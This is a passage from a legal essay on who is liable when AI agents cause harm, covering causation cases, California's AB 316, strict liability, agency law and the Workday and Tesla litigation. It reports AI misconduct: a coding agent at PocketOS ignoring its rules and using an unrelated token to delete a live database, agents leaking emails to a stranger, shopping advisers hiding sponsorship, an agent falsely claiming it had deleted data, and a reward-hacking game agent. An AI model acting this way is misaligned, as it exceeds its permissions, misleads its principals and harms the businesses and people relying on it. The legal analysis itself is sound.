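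Those are reasons of policy, and a defendant could reply that they have nothing to do with what caused the harm. But even a person's free choice does not always break the chain of causation. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), three officers took a group of young offenders to an island and went to bed instead of watching them. Seven of the boys escaped in the night, boarded a yacht and damaged another one. Nobody had told them to, but the House of Lords held that the government could be liable because the officers should have expected an escape by boat.

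California's Supreme Court reasoned the same way in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener who reached its roving disc jockey. Two teenagers raced after his car, and one of them forced another driver off the road and killed him. The court held the station liable because its contest had made reckless driving likely, even though the teenager had chosen to drive that way.

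In both cases, the choice that supposedly broke the chain of causation was the danger a careful defendant would have guarded against. Many AI accidents are similar. A company deploys an agent because it selects its own steps, so the company has reason to guard against bad selections and will find it hard to present one as an outside event. A hacker taking over the agent would more plausibly be a superseding cause, at least if the company had secured the agent properly.

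### How much the defendant had to foresee

Courts ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact way it came about. It therefore usually doesn't matter that nobody foresaw the machine's choice, though this is often true.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys went exploring, and a lamp fell into the hole and exploded, badly burning one of them. The explosion was a freak event, but the House of Lords held the employer liable because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might be burned. The landowner is in the same position if she sets her robot to work beside an occupied house. She need not have foreseen which tree it would cut or why it would misjudge the lean, because a tree falling on the roof is the obvious risk of the job.

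A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked an asbestos cement cover into a vat of molten liquid. A minute or two afterwards, an unknown chemical reaction made the vat erupt and burn a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable because the eruption, unlike a splash, was not foreseeable. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, since both victims were burned by something hot. The outcome depends largely on how broadly a judge describes the type of harm.

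The autonomy argument is strongest when a machine causes a type of harm that its user could not have foreseen. A robot told to clear a plot of trees might use its internet connection to shut down the district's electricity so that it can work near a cable, and a factory five miles away might lose a day's production. Someone who sends out a machine to fell trees would not ordinarily take precautions against a blackout, so she could argue that this type of harm was unforeseeable. That defence would be equally good if a simple wiring fault had caused the blackout, so it does not depend on the machine's autonomy.

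The claimant might reply that the harm was foreseeable because everyone knows AI agents do strange things. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, describes a system that learned to play a boat-racing video game. It went in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. If such stories made every strange harm foreseeable, foreseeability would no longer limit liability. A more moderate view is that each well-publicised accident makes harm *of that kind* foreseeable. On this view, a company whose agent deletes someone's data in late 2026 can hardly claim that nobody had heard of such a thing, but the landowner could still argue that the blackout was unforeseeable.

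A defendant can also defeat a negligence claim by showing that it took every reasonable precaution, whether or not the machine was autonomous. Autonomy therefore adds little to the existing defences. It helps a careless defendant only if the harm was of an unforeseeable type.

### California's AB 316

California has abolished the defence that a machine acted autonomously through AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. The final Assembly vote was 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

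The provision, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It covers the developer of a model, a firm that adapts it, a business that deploys it and a private person who gives it a task, with no exception for small companies. Its broad definition of AI would include the landowner's robot, because the term means any machine-based system, at whatever level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings.

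Under the section, defendants may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. They may also offer evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault. An AI system is presumably neither a person nor an entity, so a company could not ask a jury to assign part of the fault to its own software.

The legislature added those exceptions late, on 2 September 2025. TechNet, a technology lobby group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had told legislators that they understood the bill's purpose but feared judges would use it to exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) said in response, in June, that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and that defendants could still rebut them. The amendment wrote that response into the act.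 The Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor that the amendment had removed the opposition, but the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) still listed both groups as opponents, based on a list checked on the day of the amendment.

TechNet also warned that the bill would create strict liability for any harm associated with AI. The Assembly privacy committee's staff replied, fairly, that removing one defence does not change what a plaintiff has to prove. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, objected that the bill told defendants what they could not argue before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. The act indeed gives no guidance on how to divide a loss among a developer, a deployer and a user.

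Supporters were often just as modest about what the bill would do. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy said it would not make cases any easier for plaintiffs to prove, and that it only prevented a "specious legal argument". The Children's Advocacy Institute mainly wanted to save time. It complained that courts took 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability law as a corner shop, and it expected fewer motions and appeals if defendants could not make this argument from the start. The state's fiscal staff thought the bill might instead encourage more lawsuits, with each day in court costing roughly $10,500 in staff time.

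The act changed the law only if courts would have accepted the defence without it. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully and cited only one attempt, Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. The Assembly committee's staff doubted that the defence would ever succeed, and if they were right, the act restates the law.

The California Legislature's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the last of the staff analyses, uses a hypothetical accident. A company sells navigation software for self-driving cars after skipping the recommended tests on roadworks. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping and injures a pedestrian. Under ordinary negligence law, the pedestrian should win by proving that the testing was careless, whatever the software "decided". The analysis goes further and describes the bill as closing off the argument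 that an AI system acted unforeseeably, but the amended text expressly allows evidence on foreseeability.

The two can be reconciled only by separating the purposes for which a company uses the same facts. It can call an engineer to testify that no known test would have revealed the fault, because this bears on whether the company was careless. It cannot then tell the jury that the software was an independent actor and that responsibility stops there. A judge may find this distinction hard to enforce during a trial. Still, the act prevents courts from gradually developing a doctrine that treats a machine's choice like the arsonist's, before any defendant has a strong enough case to start one. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* also treats the prohibition as narrow. As of early December 2026, no published decision appears to have applied section 1714.46.

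### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An accident in April 2026 shows which questions would remain in dispute. PocketOS, a small company, makes booking, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, it was using a coding agent made by Cursor, which sells AI programming tools. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

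PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a first-hand account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Deleting the volume required a token, a string of characters that works like a password, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account.

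The volume held the live database and its routine backups, and a single command deleted both in nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Leib (2026) reported on 30 April in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

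When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. It had guessed instead of checking, although PocketOS's project rules forbade guessing. Cursor's own instructions told it never to run destructive commands in a version-control system unless the user asked, and deleting a database is worse. The agent's answer confirms which rules were in its instructions, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model generates such a text afterwards in response to the question.

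### Instructions and permissions

The agent disobeyed its instructions but stayed within its permissions, the actions that the systems allowed. Railway's server received a valid token and carried out the command, as it would have for an engineer. Crane concluded that a system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, is advisory and that real limits must be built into tokens and servers.

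Having forbidden an act is a weak defence even for an employer, as the case of the racing London bus showed, and it is weaker still for a company using an AI agent. Telling a worker not to do something is a reasonable precaution because most workers obey, if only for fear of dismissal. If a company knows that its agent sometimes ignores written rules, a written rule is at best a partial precaution, and a court would ask why the company did not also restrict what the agent could access. In the landowner's case, the written rule would be telling the robot not to fell trees towards the house, and the restriction would be tying the beech to a winch so that it could not fall that way.

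A negligence claim would require different proof against each company. A rental firm suing PocketOS over its lost bookings could argue that PocketOS left a powerful token in a file the agent could read and kept no recent independent backup. PocketOS would answer that Railway never warned it how much the token could do. Arguing that the agent broke the rules would not help PocketOS, because losing data is an obvious risk of giving software access to a database. In California, AB 316 would also rule out that argument.

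A claim against Cursor would depend on what Cursor knew and promised. Crane cites Cursor's documentation, which described guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems. He also reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a "critical bug" in a mode meant to restrict what agents may do, after an agent deleted files despite an order to stop. Those facts would help prove that Cursor could foresee the harm. The claimant would still have to identify a safeguard that a reasonable maker of coding tools would have provided and show that it would have stopped this command. Cursor could point out that it did not put the token in the file.

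Railway's own account gives a claimant more evidence of carelessness. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, while a command sent directly to its servers took effect at once. Railway therefore already knew of an easy precaution and had not applied it everywhere. It has since done so, citing this deletion as the reason (Railway, 2026). American courts generally do not let a claimant use repairs made after an accident to prove carelessness, but the delay on the website existed before the deletion.

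The two companies disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane writes that all Railway tokens gave full access and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to one project existed, but concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and led users towards more access than they needed. A court would have to settle this before dividing fault between PocketOS and Railway.

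Anthropic was the furthest removed from the deletion. A claimant would have to show that it trained, tested or described the model carelessly, and that better work would have prevented the deletion. A developer can easily foresee that a model will sometimes break a rule, but it is much harder to prove that a reasonable developer could have released one that never did. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and left the model's role for a later article.

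All these claims face obstacles unrelated to AI. Negligence law rarely compensates for purely financial loss, as opposed to injury or damage to property, and courts disagree about whether data counts as property. Businesses with a contract between them must usually rely on its terms, which often cap the supplier's liability. The recovery of the data also reduced the damages. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers, but no lawsuit appears to have followed.

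### The FTC's argument about tools

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, takes a simpler position. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that talking about AI agents as if they were people was an attempt to shield companies from liability. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports his argument that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

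Five days later, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan reports that the inquiry covers the companies' control of their agents and incidents in which agents got out of test environments, including the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. The news came a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The accord may matter legally, because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception.

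Ferguson's remarks indicate how the FTC intends to enforce the law, but they do not bind courts. Nor is an investigation a finding that anyone broke the law. To prove an unfair practice under section 5 of the FTC Act, the agency must show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. Ferguson has insisted on that requirement. In 2024, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, and the agency set the order aside in December 2025 under his chairmanship. Holland & Knight (2026) interpret the reversal to mean that the FTC will not restrict AI tools merely because somebody could misuse them.

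The two positions are consistent. In the Rytr case, the person who ordered a fake review was the obvious wrongdoer, and the agency had not proved an injury. But the tool argument works better for Rytr's customers than for a case like PocketOS, where the tool did something nobody had told it to do. To cover such a case, the argument must also hold that whoever gives a machine a goal and the power to pursue it is responsible for how it does so. Brinsa (2026) argues this in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, where he says responsibility will follow the people who designed the instructions and granted the authority. Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails fits this view, since a good log would record who gave the agent its task and what access it had.

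Calling the agent a tool only identifies the people who might be liable. The owner of a chainsaw, for example, is not liable for every accident with it. In a negligence claim, the claimant still has to prove carelessness.

### When reasonable care is not enough

Suppose the maker of the forestry robot has tested it thoroughly, and the landowner follows the manual and watches it work. The robot still wrecks one house for every 8,000 trees it fells, and no known precaution at a sensible price would lower that rate. When the beech falls on the neighbour's roof, nobody has been careless, so the neighbour or his insurer bears the loss.

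The Trump administration is relying on lawsuits to keep AI companies careful, and this kind of case worries some lawyers who have studied that plan. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that creators are liable for what they build. She also quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

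Strict liability would close the gap. The law already imposes it in several areas, and who would be liable for an AI agent depends on which area is used as the model.

#### Animals

The traditional rule presumes that the keeper of a tiger knows it is dangerous, but makes the keeper of a tame animal strictly liable only if he knew that particular animal was dangerous. California is stricter about dogs. By statute, an owner must compensate the victim of a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. AB 316 therefore leaves a careful AI company better off than a careful Californian dog owner, so the Children's Advocacy Institute's comparison with a negligent dog owner understates the difference.

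A rule modelled on liability for animals would hold the robot's keeper, the landowner, liable. She chose to use an autonomous machine near other people when she could have hired a crew. But the requirement that the keeper know of the danger would be hard to apply to robots. A developer can change a model with an overnight update, and it is unclear whether an owner who knew how the old version behaved should count as knowing how the new one does.

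#### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts impose strict liability for some activities, such as using explosives. Under the current Restatement of tort law, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Using an ordinary AI agent is unlikely to meet either condition, because most of the harm these agents do is financial and offices everywhere use them.

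The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would extend the category of abnormally dangerous activities to the development of the most advanced AI models. Developers of these models would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and victims would not have to prove a defect. According to the institute's summary (2026), developers could never argue in defence that the model acted on its own. Deployers, startups and ordinary users would be exempt. The summary describes the development of these models as ultra-hazardous "but only when" a model causes a catastrophe. That is an odd way to classify an activity, since blasting is abnormally dangerous even when it causes no harm. The bill does have the advantage of leaving small accidents to existing law.

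#### Defective products

A victim who relies on manufacturers' strict liability has to prove that the product was defective. This is easy if one chainsaw leaves the factory with a cracked chain. If the complaint is about the design, many American courts require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is much like asking whether the manufacturer was careless. The maker of the forestry robot could reply that no better design was available. Courts have also long disagreed about whether software is a product. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the proposed federal AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers over defective designs and missing warnings.

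The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, number 2024/2853, expressly covers software and AI systems, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account its ability to keep learning. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

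The directive also helps victims prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

The neighbour could use these rules to sue the robot's maker over his crushed house, but not to sue the landowner, unless she had substantially modified the machine. He would have to persuade a court that a robot that wrecks one house per 8,000 trees is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the maker would argue that human crews do worse. PocketOS would get nothing, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes.

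A manufacturer can still argue that even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control, although states may exclude this defence in some cases. A company can therefore still plead that nobody could have predicted the machine's behaviour, but showing that the company itself was surprised is not enough.

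In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. It would have covered deployers as well as developers, but claimants would still have had to prove fault. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims against careless deployers.

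#### The CLAIM Act

In October 2026, US Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill, the CLAIM Act. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm.

The focus on third parties is sensible. PocketOS chose its suppliers and could have negotiated their terms, or at least read them. The rental customers had never heard of Cursor, and the neighbour had no say in what the landowner used to fell her trees. As reported, the draft goes further than the EU directive by making reasonable care irrelevant for developers, and it applies more widely than the Future of Life Institute's bill, which is limited to catastrophes. Congress has not enacted it.

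### The case against strict liability

One objection is that strict liability would make developers pay for other people's carelessness. Anthropic could not see the token on PocketOS's computer or change how Railway deleted files. If the developer always paid, a deployer would have less reason to restrict an agent's access, although deployers can often do this with little effort. Legislators can reduce the problem by letting a developer recover part of the money from a careless deployer after paying the neighbour. The neighbour would not have to wait for that dispute, but the developer and deployer would have to litigate fault, which strict liability was meant to avoid.

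Strict liability can also penalise a machine that is safer than the people it replaces. Suppose human crews wreck 8 houses for every 40,000 trees they fell, and half of those accidents involve carelessness, so the crews' employers pay for 4 houses. The robot, at one house per 8,000 trees, wrecks only 5, but under strict liability its maker pays for all of them, so the more dangerous method incurs lower damages. The effect disappears once the robot wrecks fewer than 4 houses, and legislators could also remove it by making human crews strictly liable. Otherwise, the rule may slow the adoption of a safer machine.

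It is also unclear what counts as harm caused by AI. The cause is obvious when a tree hits a house, but less so when a chatbot correctly explains how a lock works and a burglar uses the explanation. A rule that doesn't require fault needs some other limit, or the developer will be liable for crimes committed with accurate information. TechNet's fear of liability for anything associated with AI was misplaced as a criticism of AB 316, but it would be a fair concern about a broadly worded strict liability act. Ferguson's objection to the Rytr order is similar.

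Industry groups add that heavier liability will discourage investment. Chamber of Progress said this about AB 316, and the Assembly committee's staff replied that it was unclear why such a modest bill would have that effect. The argument is more plausible for true strict liability, since a developer cannot escape the cost by being careful. Insurance may also be hard to buy, because insurers prefer risks that affect customers one at a time. Thousands of businesses may run the same model, so a single flaw could produce claims from all of them at once.

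Some legislators want to keep the requirement of fault but define it more precisely. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Courts could then look for a specific precaution, which would spare the claimant a long argument about what careful developers do. If a developer had set reasonable limits and its agent still broke into a company's network, the developer would not be liable under the bill. The company would have to bear the loss or find someone else who had been careless.

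## Whether an AI system can be a legal agent, and whose

The landowner is liable for her gardener's careless cut even if she was careful herself, but if her robot makes the same cut, the neighbour usually has to prove that someone was careless. Some lawyers would remove that difference by treating the robot as her agent. American law does not currently treat robots as agents, because it defines agency by consent, control and loyalty, and assumes that an agent can be held liable for his own wrongs. Whether the law could make an exception for machines depends on the purpose of each requirement.

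### Consent, control, loyalty and the ability to pay

Agency normally requires the agent's consent, which software cannot give. Someone switches it on, and it cannot refuse the work or resign. In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) argues that this does not matter because agency can arise from the circumstances, so a machine can become an agent when someone activates it. That goes further than the usual rule, which treats the circumstances as evidence that a person agreed. But consent mainly protects the agent, who takes on duties and may have to pay for breaking them. Roman slaves never agreed to act for their masters, yet a contract a slave made on his master's orders still bound the master. A legislature that only wanted to make a machine's owner liable could drop the consent requirement.

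The landowner has partial control over the robot, because the landowner can stop it or give it new instructions, even if it does not always obey. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, object that users share control with companies they never deal with. One firm trains the model, another may run it and a third writes its standing instructions, and the user can neither see nor change most of what these firms do. Strangers can also take control. Cheong and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails, including bank details and medical records, after someone who was not the owner said the request was urgent. People can be tricked in the same way, although a human gardener knows who employs him.

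Lior considers a duty of loyalty unnecessary for machines because they have no interests of their own to put first. She expects them to be too loyal instead, and quotes a writer on robot law who had watched humanoid robots try to touch the left ear with the right hand, most of which tried to reach it through the head.

An AI system with no interests of its own can still serve the interests of someone other than its user. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models as shopping advisers, in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. An estate agent who did that for a secret commission would breach their duty. With software, the duty has to fall on the company behind it, and the legal scholar Jack Balkin would place it there. Complete loyalty to the user would also be dangerous, because an AI agent that ignored its developer's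 safety limits on request could help with crimes.

Finally, an AI system has no money, and the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter it. Lior calls it *judgment-proof*, meaning that it could not pay the damages a court would award. Many employees could not pay for a house they destroyed at work either, but their employers are still liable. The system's inability to pay is a problem only if it is supposed to pay instead of its owner, and Lior wants to label it an "agent" so that the claim goes to a human principal.

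### The missing wrong

Even if the law waived all these requirements, simply calling the landowner the robot's principal would not help the neighbour. Vicarious liability still requires the delegate to have committed a wrong, and a robot that owes no duties cannot commit one.

Lior would make the principal strictly liable. An employee can leave the job to pursue personal business (a "frolic"), but a machine has no personal business, so she treats everything it does as part of the job. Cheong and colleagues start from the same fact but conclude that the doctrine does not fit, because courts decide where a job ends partly by looking for personal motives and human failings such as drunkenness, and a machine has neither. Both arguments imply that the usual limit on an employer's liability would never apply to a machine's owner, which leaves strict liability. Lior accepts that strict liability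 matters more to her than a perfect analogy. It must then be defended against the usual objections, and the comparison with employees does little to answer them.

A court could instead judge the machine's conduct as if a person had done it. The owner would pay if a careful tree surgeon would not have made the robot's cut, but not if hidden rot brought the tree down. Suppose the robot wrecks five houses for every 40,000 trees, and careful humans would have avoided three of those five accidents. Owners who had taken every reasonable precaution would pay for no houses under negligence law, three under this test and five under Lior's rule. The test is harder to apply when a machine fails in a way no person would, or has abilities no person has. A court would then have to decide what a reasonable machine does, and Cheong and colleagues point out that no profession has set such a standard.

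Some wrongs also require a state of mind. A seller commits fraud only if he knows that his statement is false or does not care whether it is true. Daniel Gervais and John Nay would use the idea of a "phantom agent" to infer intent from function. Suppose an AI sales agent tells a buyer that a roof is sound, although it has a survey on file reporting a leak. A court could ask what information the system had and what the statement was meant to achieve, without deciding whether software believes anything. This would help in cases like *Quoine*, where the majority had only a programmer's knowledge to examine. But almost any output can be described as serving some goal, so courts would need a way to distinguish a lie from an error that happened to help the sale.

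### Contracts and design

The missing wrong is no obstacle in contract law, where the issue is authority. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued that the law could treat artificial agents as legal agents without first making them legal persons. That would sometimes help the user. When the landowner's purchasing software paid $14,000 for a tractor despite its $10,000 limit, the order was her own act under the tool approach. If the software were her agent, a seller who had never heard from her would need some reason, other than the software's own offer, to believe that it was authorized to spend that much. Sellers would object that they cannot find out what limits a program has, and the statutes on automated contracting favor them.

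Agency law can also guide the people who design and regulate AI agents, whether or not courts ever apply it to software. Kolt considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods are acceptable, when the agent must report back and whether it may pass work to other agents. Agency law already has rules on these matters for human agents. Riedl and Desai find that computer scientists have studied the problem of incomplete instructions but have paid much less attention to loyalty and to the outsiders an agent deals with.

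The duty to disclose is one example of how hard agency rules are to build into an AI system. A human agent must tell the principal what she would want to know. Cheong and colleagues describe an AI agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names, when it had removed them from its memory file but not from the text of the current session. They also cite a finding that the computing used on the same coding task could vary thirtyfold between runs, so an agent may be unable to tell the principal beforehand what a job will cost.

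Kolt doubts that the usual ways of keeping agents honest will work well for AI agents, because software can make decisions too quickly and opaquely for a principal to monitor, and it does not respond to pay or punishment as people do. He calls for technical and legal systems that make AI agents' activities visible and assign liability for them. Such measures should prevent some accidents and make others easier to investigate, but they do not by themselves settle who must pay when an AI agent damages a neighbour's house.

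### Legal standing for AI systems

The law could also make AI systems legal persons that owe duties, commit a wrong when they breach them, and can pay compensation. It already treats companies as legal persons, though they have no minds of their own. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but the Commission never proposed it. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

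*How to Count AIs*, a paper on identifying AI agents and holding someone liable for them, proposes companies that people would own and AI systems would run. Such a company could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Because software can be copied, split up or deleted, a victim may not be able to tell which system did the damage. A registered company would give the victim a named defendant with assets of its own.

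Critics of legal standing for AI fear that it would shield owners from liability. Suppose the landowner puts her robot into a company with $50,000 in the bank, and the robot does $400,000 of damage to the neighbour's house. Unless the neighbour can prove that she was careless, he recovers $50,000, and she keeps the profits she has already taken out. A Roman master whose slave traded with a *peculium* had much the same protection.

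The same objection applies to ordinary companies, which also offer this protection. But a company with no human staff leaves the victim fewer people to sue, and an owner could set up hundreds of them cheaply. Lawmakers could require each company to carry enough insurance to pay the neighbour, but he would also be paid if the law required the landowner to insure her robot. With insurance in place, the main remaining advantage of separate standing is that it helps to identify the machine.

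### Who the principal would be

If an AI system were an agent, its principal might be the user who set the task, the deployer that gave it tools and permissions, or the developer. Lior prefers to choose whoever was best able to supervise and direct the machine, though she also considers whoever sent it on its mission. In her example, a shopping centre's security robot runs over an infant in the car park. If the centre owns the robot and chooses its route, the centre is the principal. If the designer knew about the fault and had not updated the software, the designer is also a principal. If a hacker takes control, she would usually hold the designer or manufacturer liable, because the hacker is hard to find and the owner could have done little to stop the attack.

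This test is flexible, but the parties may not know who the principal is until after an accident, which makes it harder to decide who should buy insurance. Lior accepts this drawback and opposes naming the principal by statute.

Christina Lee argues that developers are "shadow principals" because they also direct the agent, out of sight of the user who seems to be in charge. The sponsored shopping advice fits this description, since someone other than the shopper decided what the software would favour.

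Influence alone should not make someone a principal. The college that taught the gardener to fell trees affects every cut he makes, but it is not his principal, because he does not work for it and it cannot give him orders. A developer that can alter a model overnight and earns money from each task is much more closely connected to the model's work. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download has given up most of that control. For that reason, *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) concludes that no agency relationship arises between the publisher of such a model and an employer that runs it. Lee's argument therefore works best against companies that keep the model on their own servers.

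### Mobley v. Workday

One American court has allowed a claim that a company supplying AI software was its customers' agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023, he sued Workday but none of the employers.

Victims usually invoke agency law to hold the principal liable, but Mobley used it to sue the agent, Workday, because federal discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. Workday is a company, so it can owe duties and pay damages, and the case avoids the problem that software cannot itself commit a legal wrong.

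In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let part of the case against Workday proceed. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, as the law firm Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. But she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving claims of *disparate impact*, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group whatever its purpose.

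Lin contrasted Workday with the seller of a spreadsheet program that an employer uses to sort people by date of birth and exclude everyone over forty. That program only carries out the employer's choice, whereas Workday's software, as Mobley described it, was "participating in the decisionmaking process".

Employers cannot see how the software ranks people, so they seem to lack the control that agency requires. Chang answers that they keep the right to control the software because they can switch features off, override a result or end the contract. Nearly every customer can end a contract, so that right is weak evidence of control, but the power to override individual rejections is closer to an employer's control over staff. Chang would also treat a vendor as an agent if it only makes recommendations but recruiters almost always follow them. Lior, discussing a similar case, would look first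 to the employer that adopted a biased algorithm's results, and also to the algorithm's creators if they had built in the criteria.

California has adopted a rule like Lin's. Since October 2025, its employment regulations have defined an agent as anyone acting on an employer's behalf to exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through an automated system.

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which applicants can choose to join. Workday argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, a view two federal appeals courts have taken, according to HR Dive. Lin did not accept the argument. Claims under California law also survived because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims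 Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for further classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated or that Workday was anyone's agent.

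### How a jury divided fault in Benavides v. Tesla

If several people were at fault, a court does not need to identify a single principal. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

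Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that the car was defective. They said it should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot in that area, used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and braked for hazards outside its lane. In August 2025, a Miami jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla.

Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The total of $42.6 million was 33 per cent of a loss of about $129 million. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla did not have to cover the share of McGee, who had already settled with the victims. McGee's carelessness therefore reduced the compensation Tesla owed but was not a complete defence. The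 jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also warns that the verdict penalises Tesla for offering one safety technology without adding others.

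Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million. The punitive award is nearly five times that share, but only about one and a half times the victims' total loss. The court appears not to have published a ruling by early December 2026.

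### When one party cannot pay

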